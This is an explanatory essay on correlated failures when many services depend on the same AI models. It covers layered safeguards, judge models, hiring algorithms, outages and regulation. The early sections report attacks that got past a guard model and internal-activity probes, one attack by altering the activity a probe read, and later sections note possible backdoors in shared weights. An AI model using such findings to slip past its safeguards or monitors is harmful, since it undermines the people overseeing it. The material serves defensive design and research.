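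In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model, using attackers who knew the defences. The same harmful requests tended to get past different safeguards, but the overlap was no greater than repeated runs of one attack on the unprotected model could explain. This suggests that some requests are easy to get answered whatever the defence, but it is unclear how much the safeguards' common features contributed.

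Only one safeguard, a separate guard model, made a large difference. It cut the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. A different attack got past it 19% of the time with one-thirtieth of the search effort, so a filter's score against one attack may be a poor guide to how well it stops another.

Two of the safeguards were probes, simple classifiers that read the internal activity of the model they protected. One of them is the clearest case here of a filter failing along with its model. It was good at telling ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones but blocked none of the attacks, because the attacks also changed the activity it was reading.

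Anthropic's results with probes were much better. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of a probe inside Claude and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. The probe and a small classifier also worked better together than either alone. But that comparison used a fixed collection of old jailbreaks that nobody had tuned against the probe. Anthropic's probe also read every layer of the model, while each of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes read only one.

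None of these experiments compares two otherwise identical filters, one built from the protected model and one from an unrelated model, so they can't show how much of the overlap comes from a common base. They do suggest that a firm gains more from adding a check that works differently than from adding another language model to read the same text.

Extra filters also add false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full set of safeguards wrongly refused 83% of harmless test requests, though they had predicted 60% from testing each safeguard separately. An engineering firm could avoid much of this by checking its agent's actions instead of words. For example, it could require a person's approval for any order above a fixed sum. This check wouldn't block ordinary questions, and a successful jailbreak still couldn't raise the limit.

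## When many services depend on the same few models

Services that share a model can also fail together without an attacker. In a common-cause failure, several components fail at once for the same reason, such as a faulty update or a question that misleads every copy of a model. Engineers worried about these failures long before AI, because a backup is useless if the fault that stops the main system also stops the backup.

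### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose a firm runs two checkers on its AI agent's work, and each misses 1% of errors. If they miss errors independently, both will miss the same error an average of once in 10,000 errors (0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's misses have a cause that affects both. That cause alone lets 0.1% of errors past the pair. Each checker also misses about 0.9% of errors for reasons of its own, so both miss the same error independently about 0.0081% of the time (0.009 × 0.009). In total, the pair misses about 0.108% of errors, or one in 925, which is almost 11 times as many as the firm expected. A third checker with the same weakness would hardly help, since the shared cause would still let through one error in 1,000.

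The effect on a whole economy is different. Take 100 services that each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day. On average one fails per day, whether or not they depend on each other. Dependence changes how the failures bunch together. If *n* services each fail with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number that fail is

*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

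The part before the second bracket is the variance for independent services. The second bracket adds the overlap between each service and the other *n* − 1.

| Correlation *r* | Average number failing | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50.0 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 9.9 |

If 100 services each fail one day in 100, and their failures are independent, ten or more fail on the same day about once in 36,000 years. If the correlation between their failures is 1, all 100 fail together one day in 100, and none fail on the other days.

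Each owner has one bad day in 100 either way, so has little reason to pay extra for an unusual supplier. The people who use the services may care a lot, because they can usually work around one failure but not 100 at once.

### The argument over Windows

Security researchers had this debate about operating systems two decades ago. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk because nearly all personal computers had the same flaws. They compared it to farming, where a single disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. According to EDRi, a European digital rights group, they wanted governments to recognize that competition policy had become entangled with security policy. The consulting company @stake, where Geer was chief technical officer, dismissed him and said he had released the report without its approval.

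Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* quotes a critic, Gartenberg, who replied that any popular system attracts attackers, and that they would follow people who moved to other systems. Macintosh users had plenty of viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple's market share was above 10%.

Both sides could be right, because they were discussing different parts of the formula. Gartenberg's objection is about *p*, the chance that any one machine suffers an attack, which might not fall if people used more kinds of system. Geer's argument is about *r*. With three equally popular systems, a program like Slammer could reach only a third of the machines at once, even if such programs became three times as common. But a firm that runs three systems has three sets of flaws, so diversity is a poor defence against an intruder who needs only one way in.

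Microsoft later added some diversity within Windows. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) describes Microsoft's plan to scramble code in Windows Vista, which Geer took as "total vindication". Scrambling puts parts of a program at different memory addresses on different machines, so an attack that relies on a particular address may fail on the next machine. It doesn't protect against a mistake in the program's design, like the one in Log4j.

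### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

A more thorough remedy, called N-version programming and dating from 1978, is to have several teams write the same program separately and put the programs' outputs to a vote. The Airbus A310 used a form of it, with two programs controlling its wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. The method improves reliability most if separately written programs fail independently, and for years its supporters mostly assumed that they did.

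In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed a trial of 200 cases, the researchers ran them all on the same million random cases and compared their results with those of a well-tested reference program.

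Of the 27 programs, six never failed, another 17 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and the other four were right in more than 99%. Yet in some cases eight programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, the chance of this happening at all in a million cases would be less than one in ten billion, even with the highest failure rates these figures allow.

The students could make the same mistakes without copying each other. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people tend to go wrong in similar places, such as boundary conditions. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar.

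Supporters of N-version programming objected to the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The experiment was limited because it covered only one problem and many of the programmers had little work experience. It shows that an engineer can't work out the combined reliability of several versions by multiplying their failure rates, but it doesn't show that extra versions are useless.

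Testing the combination directly is often impractical too. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the reliability aircraft need. For example, if two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs and their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in ten billion runs. An engineer would need tens of billions of runs to check this.

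Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that the idea has become attractive again because AI has made extra versions cheap to produce. But if one model writes every version, they share an author as well as a specification. A developer should probably expect them to overlap at least as much as the students' programs did.

### How often models make the same mistake

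Different AI models often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two public collections of multiple-choice results and looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong:

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
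| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even across different companies and designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

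These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often a second model would have caught the first one's mistake. The answer key may also be wrong when every model agrees on a different answer, so some of the shared mistakes may not be mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in a large test that all 37 of its models got wrong. On one of them, every model chose the same answer, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did.

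Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a more general difficulty in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Suppose half the questions on a test are hard, and two unrelated models each miss 20% of the hard questions and none of the easy ones. Each model is wrong 10% of the time, so multiplying their error rates predicts that both will be wrong on 1% of the questions. The true figure is 2%, even though the models are unrelated, because all their mistakes fall on the hard half.

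Jo and colleagues therefore estimated the difficulty of each question, using a method used to design school exams. This removed much of the apparent excess agreement, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. But the method estimates difficulty from how many models get a question wrong, so a weakness the models share can look like a hard question. When the researchers applied it to OpenAI's models alone, the correlation between them seemed to disappear, then returned as they added models from other companies. They concluded that they couldn't tell from the Helm data whether the monoculture was real, but that some real monoculture remains in the Hugging Face data, where models grouped by who made them rather than by what they were good at.

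When a firm's two models fail together, the damage is the same whatever the cause, but the remedy differs. If the models share a blind spot, a model trained differently might not have it. If the question is hard, the firm needs a different kind of check, such as a calculation or an engineer's review.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared mistakes are one reason, since models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. But a vote that counts weak and strong models equally could lose to the best model even without shared mistakes.

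At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but chance alone could produce a figure that high. On questions with four options, 15 random guesses would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

### When one model marks another's work

In the 1980s some engineers proposed testing safety software by running two versions and accepting any output they agreed on. This way they didn't have to work out the right answers, but the test missed every mistake the versions shared. Developers now often use one AI model to grade another's answers, which has the same weakness.

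Kim and colleagues graded models by whether their answers matched those of a judge model. This method overrated models less accurate than the judge, because it counted a wrong answer as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it gave them no credit for correctly answering questions the judge had got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether this favours models that resemble the judge. They measured similarity as

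(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 81% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 0.3%, so they would agree on about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is about 0.46, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

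Nine models then judged other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, with correlations between similarity and marks of 0.35 to 0.65 even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% right against 41%). A firm therefore can't ensure a judge is neutral just by choosing a model that isn't being graded.

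Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. Jo and colleagues' objection applies here, because better models may mostly miss the hardest questions. Either way, the mistakes that remain become harder for another model to catch.

### People whom every employer rejects

A shared model can also repeat the same mistake about one person. If every employer screens applicants with the same algorithm, someone it wrongly marks down may be rejected everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested whether this is more likely when systems share components. Shared training data tended to make outcomes more alike, but the results for shared foundation models were mixed.

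Sharing an algorithm can harm employers too, even if it is better than what each used before. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can happen when two firms take turns hiring from the same pool. In a small example, three people apply, only one would do the job well, and each firm hires one person. A coin toss decides which firm goes first.

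| Who ranks the applicants | Good applicant first | Good applicant second | Good applicant last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own recruiter | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The shared algorithm | 55% | 25% | 20% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on one list, and one of them gets the good applicant 80% of the time. If both use their own recruiters, one of them gets the good applicant 82.5% of the time, because the second firm has an independent chance to correct the first firm's mistake. Yet each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. Against a rival that uses the algorithm, a firm gets the good applicant 40% of the time if it also uses the algorithm and 39.6% if it uses its own recruiters. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm and end up worse off than if neither had.

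Separate judgment loses its advantage if the algorithm is accurate enough. If the algorithm ranked the good applicant first 70% of the time and second 20% of the time, the firms would be better off sharing it.

The best evidence from real hiring comes from pymetrics, a company whose algorithms score applicants on how they play online games. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained its records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. If the ten decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 0.02% of people would have been rejected from all ten.

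Some of these people may have been unsuited to the jobs they chose, so the researchers ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models. Each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. In a simulation of a wider but realistic job search, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

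Bommasani and colleagues attribute the repeated rejections to the common vendor, partly because an earlier study of 108 large American companies found almost exactly the number that independent decisions would produce. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the earlier study sent out invented applications designed to be about equally attractive, which gave employers little reason to agree about them. Real applicants differ in ability, and careful employers would agree about some of them even without a shared vendor. The pymetrics data shows that rejections cluster, but not how much of the clustering comes from the vendor.

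Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question whether this kind of exclusion is a good objection to shared algorithms. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten will be left without work however employers rank them. Under a shared ranking, the runner-up at one firm becomes the first choice at the next. They accept that several independent algorithms can bring in more information than one, but a single system that combined those algorithms could do at least as well, if anyone could build it in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also found no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of a hiring market.

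The argument about jobs depends on a fixed number of places. As Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge, it fails if employers hire everyone who scores above a set threshold. An automated identity check accepts everyone above a threshold in the same way, and a shared error could lock someone out of every service that uses it.

Kim and colleagues simulated both situations with language models that ranked real résumés. When 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, even though every firm used a different model. If the firms' choices had been independent, 0.3% would have got none. When the researchers fixed the number of jobs instead, hired applicants got employers they liked better if all the firms used the same model. The firms did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models made more similar mistakes than randomly selected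 models did, but in this case their accuracy mattered more than diversity.

### Outages and quality faults

Besides making the same mistakes in judgment, services that depend on one provider can all stop working at once. Separate servers don't prevent this if the provider makes the same change to all of them.

On June 9, 2025, a routine operating system update on OpenAI's GPU servers restarted a program that manages network connections. The program conflicted with another networking tool and deleted the routes the servers used to send data, which disconnected a large number of them from the network. At the worst point, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of requests from other companies' software failed. Full recovery took more than 15 hours, partly because OpenAI had no emergency tool for quickly reconnecting the servers.

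Spare servers offered limited protection, because they could receive the same update. OpenAI responded by switching off automatic daily updates on these machines so that it could schedule and control the updates itself. Updating a few machines first and waiting takes some extra time, but it lets engineers find a fault before it reaches all the machines.

The outage of June 2, 2026 came from a shared service rather than identical copies. OpenAI (2026) traced it to a settings change that made one internal program repeatedly connect to a common backend, using up capacity that other products needed. Codex, the company's programming agent, wrongly told customers that they had sent too many requests. Some ChatGPT users couldn't log in, and software that called the models directly got slower answers. The disruption lasted a little over two hours. A customer who kept Codex as a backup for ChatGPT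 could have lost both.

Neither account measures what happened to businesses that relied on these services, but a rough calculation shows how a partial outage can become a nearly total one. Suppose an agent must call a model ten times to finish a task, and a quarter of calls fail at random. Without retries, it finishes 5.6% of its tasks. If it tries each call up to three times, it finishes about 85%. However, many customers retrying at once can overload a recovering service.

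A fault that lowers the quality of answers is harder to notice than an outage. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) says that one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, 2025, and got worse in the last week. Another bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5, and Anthropic later added that it had also affected Opus 3. The bugs affected Anthropic's chatbot, its programming tool and other companies' products.

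The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three causes: the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, produced odd characters or broken code, and chose worse responses more often than it should have. According to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*, the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. Anthropic admitted that its staff had taken too long to notice, and thanked users whose detailed reports helped it find the bugs.

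These bugs were in the infrastructure that runs the models, not in the weights. A firm could therefore have tested Sonnet 4 thoroughly in July, changed nothing, and received worse answers in August.

### What a second supplier adds

A second supplier helps most with outages. Suppose two suppliers are each unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages were independent, both would be down together for only 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of their downtime had a shared cause, such as a cloud company they both rent from, both would be down together for about nine and a half hours a year. That is still almost nine-tenths less downtime than with one supplier.

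In practice the benefit may be smaller, because customers who all leave a failed supplier at once can overload the next one. The firm also has to keep its prompts and tools working with both models, and sharing data with a second supplier adds another place where it could leak.

Buying one model through two companies gives only part of this protection. In 2025 Anthropic offered Claude through its own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, on several kinds of hardware, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). A customer with accounts at two of these services might escape a fault in one company's servers. But both services use the same model weights, so a question that misleads the model on one will mislead it on the other, and a jailbreak may also work on both.

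To catch wrong answers, the firm has to send the same question to two different models and compare the results. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of questions, both are wrong on 5%, and they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those, as the Helm models did. They then agree on a wrong answer 3% of the time, so the firm catches 70% of the mistakes it would have got from one model. Someone has to settle the 12% of questions on which the models disagree, and the firm pays for every question twice. This is worthwhile for a bridge design but probably not for routine email.

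Quality faults are the hardest to guard against, because a degraded model still replies and nothing triggers the firm's software to switch. The firm could send each supplier 20 problems with known answers every morning and check whether the score drops. If a fault affected 16% of requests, it would almost certainly affect at least one of the 20. If it affected only 1%, the test would miss it on about four mornings in five.

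## Deciding when sharing is a liability

A second supplier is only one way to deal with a mechanism that many users depend on. A firm can also accept the sharing, divide the shared state, give each user a copy, or have experts check the shared part more strictly. Some of these remedies work on shared state and others on common design:

| Choice | Effect on shared state | Effect on common design | Main cost |
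|---|---|---|---|
| Keep sharing | None | None | Users bear any leaks and joint failures |
| Partition the state | Removes it from the divided part | None | Less reuse, more idle capacity |
| Give each user a copy | Removes it if the copies share no other hardware or service | None | More storage, and a patch for every copy |
| Use different designs | Removes it only if the designs also run separately | Reduces it, though different designs can share mistakes | A second product to buy, test and maintain |
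| Certify the shared part | Closes the channels that the checkers look for | Removes the flaws that the specification forbids | Expert work and slower changes |

An organization can easily choose a remedy that doesn't address its problem. A hospital that moves an open-weight model to its own server no longer shares a cache with other users, but any jailbreak for that model works as well as before. A firm that buys two different models through one reseller may catch more wrong answers, but it loses access to both if the reseller's login service fails.

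Certification works well for a small part that seldom changes, such as the seL4 kernel, but it works poorly for a foundation model because nobody can write a complete specification of what the model should say. Stricter checking of a model mostly means more testing, which can miss flaws.

### Kemmerer's shared resource matrix

Choosing a remedy requires knowing what the users share. In 1983, the computer scientist Richard Kemmerer published a methodical way to find out, the shared resource matrix. Each attribute of each shared resource gets a row, so a file's lock and its contents have separate rows. Each operation a user can perform gets a column. The analyst writes M in a cell if the operation can modify the attribute, and R if the operation's result depends on it. A row that contains both letters is a possible channel.

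According to Kemmerer, a storage channel works only if both parties can access the same attribute, the sender can change it, the receiver can detect the change, and the two have some way to start and to stay synchronized. In Lampson's example, the two clock files kept them synchronized. A timing channel also requires the receiver to have a clock.

The matrix can also show indirect routes. If some operation reads attribute A and changes attribute B, anyone who can read B may learn something about A. The analyst therefore adds an R for A wherever there is one for B, and repeats this until no new marks appear. Each remaining row needs a remedy unless the two parties are allowed to communicate anyway or the signal carries no useful information.

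The method finds only the attributes that the analyst includes in the description of the system. It also does not cover common design, since identical copies can share a flaw without anyone changing anything.

### A hospital, a law firm and a marketing agency

Suppose that a hospital, a law firm and a marketing agency buy an AI assistant from one reseller, which reaches a provider's model through a single account. The reseller keeps one memory for the assistant. Every month it also trains one adapter on documents from its customers, although the hospital has refused to supply any. In this version of the matrix, the columns are customers instead of operations, to show who could learn about whom:

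| Attribute | Hospital | Law firm | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts in the prompt cache | Change and sense | Change and sense | Change and sense |
| Entries in the agent's memory | Change and sense | Change and sense | Change and sense |
| The adapter's weights | Sense | Change and sense | Change and sense |
| The base model's weights | Sense | Sense | Sense |
| The safety classifier's weights | Sense | Sense | Sense |
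| Requests the account may still send this minute | Change and sense | Change and sense | Change and sense |

The hospital's refusal prevents it from changing the adapter directly, but its information can still reach the adapter if the monthly training job also reads the agent's memory. Everyone who can sense the adapter can then indirectly sense the memory, including whatever the hospital's staff told the assistant. Giving each customer a separate memory would not prevent this as long as the training job reads all of them.

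The last row is easy to overlook because it has nothing to do with AI. If the agency launches a campaign and uses up the account's allowance, the hospital's requests fail. The reseller can reserve a share of the allowance for each customer, though some of it will go unused.

The reseller should partition the prompt cache by giving each customer a separate isolation key. The law firm might represent a patient who is suing the hospital, so even a yes-or-no test of whether a draft letter is cached could do harm. Customers can still share the reseller's own standard instructions if these are public, so the added cost can be small. The reseller can't safely avoid that cost altogether, because any benefit a customer gets from another's cached text also reveals something about that text.

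Separate stores, one for each customer, are the best fit for the agent's memory. A single store with a filter would cost less, but one bug in the filter could expose all three customers. The law firm should divide its own store by client case, since its lawyers may have to keep one client's affairs from colleagues who work for another. To regain some of the reuse lost by separating the stores, the reseller could have a person approve general tips, such as how to export a calendar, and copy them to every store.

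The adapter is harder to divide because training mixes its sources, so each customer needs a separate one. Differential privacy would be a poor alternative with only two contributors, because hiding whether the law firm took part would mean hiding nearly everything the adapter learned from it. The hospital might not need an adapter if the assistant could look up treatment guidelines in a database that staff can correct.

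All three customers should probably share the base weights. Private copies of an open-weight model would still have the same design, and each customer would have to install its own fixes. The hospital should test every new version before its staff rely on it. Where a wrong answer could kill, it also needs a different kind of check, such as ordinary software that rejects any drug dose above a fixed limit, regardless of the model's output. The law firm can check every cited case against a legal database, and the agency may need only an editor.

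The safety classifier is also worth sharing, since a new attack on one customer leads to a repair for all of them. But it will probably raise more false alarms for a hospital toxicologist who asks about lethal doses than for a copywriter. The provider could set a different threshold for verified hospital staff, but only if the reseller passes on who is asking. The provider also needs to know this if it suspends accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifier, because the agency's misuse could otherwise cut off the hospital. The account's record of violations therefore belongs in the matrix too.

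### When one shared service is safer

The 1975 tutorial gave little space to the advantages of a common mechanism, and some of them, such as faster repair, have grown since. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reports that security agencies think AI could make it faster and cheaper to find and exploit flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned of greater risk to organizations that can't keep up with the faster patch cycle. A small clinic with one part-time technician is unlikely to keep up, but a provider with a security team on duty can patch the clinic's service along with everybody else's.

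A central team can also see attacks that no single customer would notice. If someone tries one hostile prompt on each of a thousand customers, the provider sees all thousand odd requests, while each customer sees only its own.

The certification problem raised in the tutorial can become an advantage when a service is provided centrally. If the most demanding user is a large bank, the clinic gets a service that has passed the bank's inspection. Customers can also split the cost of inspection. The consultation draft of the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) mentions pooled audits, in which several institutions arrange a joint inspection of a supplier.

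Secrecy is another reason to limit the number of copies. Suppose ten companies hold the same customer list, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it this year. If the leaks are independent, the chance that at least one company leaks it is 9.6%. If only one company with the same security held the list, the chance would be 1%. A second leak does little extra harm once the list is public, so spreading the list adds risk without much benefit.

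### When it is more dangerous

Sharing is harder to defend when users distrust each other. The three customers in the example would gain little from sharing one memory and could lose a lawsuit because of it. Sharing is also harder to defend when users have no alternative, because they then have little influence over the provider and can't continue if it fails.

Whether sharing is a liability also depends on how harm grows with the number of simultaneous failures. Suppose ten hospitals in one region each lose their AI system on 1% of days. If one system fails, that hospital can send some patients to the other nine, but if all ten fail at once, there is nowhere to send them. Let the harm be the square of the number of simultaneous failures, so one failure does 1 unit of harm and ten do 100.

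The average harm is 0.109 units a day with independent failures and 1 unit a day with one shared system that also fails on 1% of days. To break even, the shared system would have to fail on only 0.109% of days, about a ninth as often as the separate ones. If harm rose in proportion to the number of failures, any improvement in reliability would justify sharing. Nobody seems to have measured which curve is more accurate for hospitals that use AI, and the answer probably depends on whether staff can still work without it.

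A provider can maintain one version of its software while giving every customer a separate cache and memory. This reduces leaks between customers, which come mostly from shared state, and preserves rapid repair and pooled audits, which come from everyone running the same code. Customers lose some reuse but keep most of the security benefits of sharing. Monitoring is an exception, since a team that looks for attacks across all customers has to collect some of their traffic in one place. Separating state also leaves the risk that all customers fail together.

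### Sharing weights but not every ability

The matrix also doesn't capture that every customer of the usual hosted model can reach all the knowledge in it. The marketing agency pays for help with slogans, but the same weights hold the chemistry knowledge that the hospital needs. In *No More, No Less*, Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) propose limiting this access for each request, following the principle of least privilege. Running a separate model for every user would cost too much, so they temporarily shrink a shared model.

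Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large tables of weights. Rauba and colleagues replace each chosen table *W* with a sum of simpler ones:

*W*(*g*) = *b*₁*a*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*_*g* *a*_*g*

Each *b* is a column of numbers and each *a* is a row, and their product is a table. The operator chooses *g*, the number of products to include. At the maximum *g*, the model has its full capability. A lower *g* leaves out the later products, and the operator can restore them for the next request.

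A table with two inputs and two outputs shows why this limits what the model can compute. Let *b*₁ be (2, 1) and *a*₁ be (1, 3). If *g* is 1, inputs *x* and *y* give the outputs 2(*x* + 3*y*) and *x* + 3*y*, so the first output is twice the second for every prompt. Let *b*₂ be (0, 1) and *a*₂ be (2, 0). If *g* is 2, the second output becomes 3*x* + 3*y*, and the two outputs can vary independently.

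Cutting products from a finished model damages it badly, so Rauba and colleagues train the model at each step both at full strength and at one randomly chosen lower setting. When the model is in use, a monitor examines each request, and a rule called the allocator picks the setting at which the model runs.

In tests on small models, lower settings reduced Pythia-1B's accuracy at judging whether brackets were balanced, mainly on the hardest examples. One allocator started low and raised the setting only when the model was uncertain. It reached the target accuracy with a lower average setting than a fixed rule needed, but it sometimes ran the model several times. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, reducing selected layers lowered scores in chemistry, or in both chemistry and biology, with no reported loss on the other measures. Simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity also recovered much less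 information at low settings, which suggests that the model was not just refusing to answer.

The method is promising but far from a reliable safeguard. Rauba and colleagues warn that prompting or further training might recover the suppressed abilities. Pythia-1B is tiny by current standards, and larger models may spread chemistry across so many layers that no setting removes it cleanly. An allocator that gives hard questions more power could also help an attacker, because dangerous questions are often hard. Capping that power according to the customer's verified role would avoid this. The agency's requests could run without advanced chemistry, however difficult they were.

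Customers would share less ability under this arrangement, but the other problems would remain. All customers would depend on the same allocator as well as the same weights. They would probably also reuse less cached text, since a model produces different keys and values at different settings.

### Where institutions draw the line

The 1975 rule is now control SA-8(2) in the security catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The text, reproduced on myctrl.tools' *SA-8(2) Least Common Mechanism*, requires an organization to apply the principle in systems or components it chooses, but doesn't specify how much sharing is too much. Its guidance covers shared variables, covert storage channels, and programs that corrupt state that others rely on. An organization could therefore satisfy the control by separating customers' data, even if every customer depends on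 one model. NIST's standard sets of controls for federal systems don't include SA-8(2), so it applies only where an organization adds it.

The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant effect on the EU market or society, and "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". That last phrase describes common design well. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate other models, partly on the basis of their reach, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Developers of all these models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

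Training compute is a poor measure of how much others depend on a model. A weaker model built into thousands of products could cause a wider failure than a stronger one with few users. The reach criterion partly corrects for this, but it relies on the number of registered users, which is hard to determine once a developer has published the model's weights.

Financial regulators pay more attention to whether a supplier is replaceable. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, supervisors consider how many important institutions rely on a technology supplier and how easily those institutions could switch. They can inspect the suppliers they designate as critical. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but none whose main business was developing AI models. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier if its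 failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Both regimes can cover a cloud company that sells access to a model without covering the model's developer.

A survey by two British regulators found that 53% of UK financial firms' high-materiality systems, those that matter most to the business, already use AI from outside suppliers (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The figure doesn't show how many of those systems rely on the same supplier, which determines whether they would fail together.

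The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 set up after the 2008 crisis to watch for risks that cross borders, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring such dependencies. Its chair, Bailey (2026), warned about the risks of frontier AI in an August letter, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. Martin reports that the letter asked firms and their suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

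Under the FSB's draft practices of June 2026, a financial institution would list its AI suppliers and the companies behind them, and could also ask how a supplier would cope with a severe shortage of hardware or energy. For its most important and riskiest uses, the institution should have an exit plan, such as another AI supplier or a way to do the work by hand. If a supplier won't provide enough information, the institution can test more, restrict the model to minor tasks or add human supervision. If that still isn't enough, it may decide not to use the model, which preserves the freedom to refuse that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted.

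The final version appeared on October 15. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), it has 12 voluntary practices, and the FSB added material on third-party risks after the consultation. DIGIT also lists the loss of workers' skills among the dangers of AI. That loss could undermine the exit plans, because staff who have not assessed a loan for three years may be unable to take over when the model stops.

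A larger weakness of plans made firm by firm is that a hundred banks could each name a sensible second supplier and all name the same one. Only an authority that can see every bank's plan is likely to notice this. The Financial Stability Board partly addresses the problem by suggesting joint tests with suppliers, and its draft notes that some countries supervise critical suppliers directly.

### Removing a shared model later

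Exit plans matter most for models that have already spread widely. On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report compares the models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the committees' warning that removing the models could likewise take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

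IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. This suggests that the difficulty of switching depends less on the model than on how much a company has built around it. But one company's estimate doesn't show how hard switching would be across the economy, and hospitals or power companies might find it much harder.

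Tracing the models may be the bigger problem. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it in a product without saying where it came from. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. IANS reports that this became public only after an independent developer identified Moonshot's model.

The committees accept that running such a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China. It doesn't remove any weakness or backdoor in the weights. The committees want American developers to offer an alternative, which would address their concern about who trained the model. But if thousands of companies then moved to the same American model, they would have as much design in common as before.

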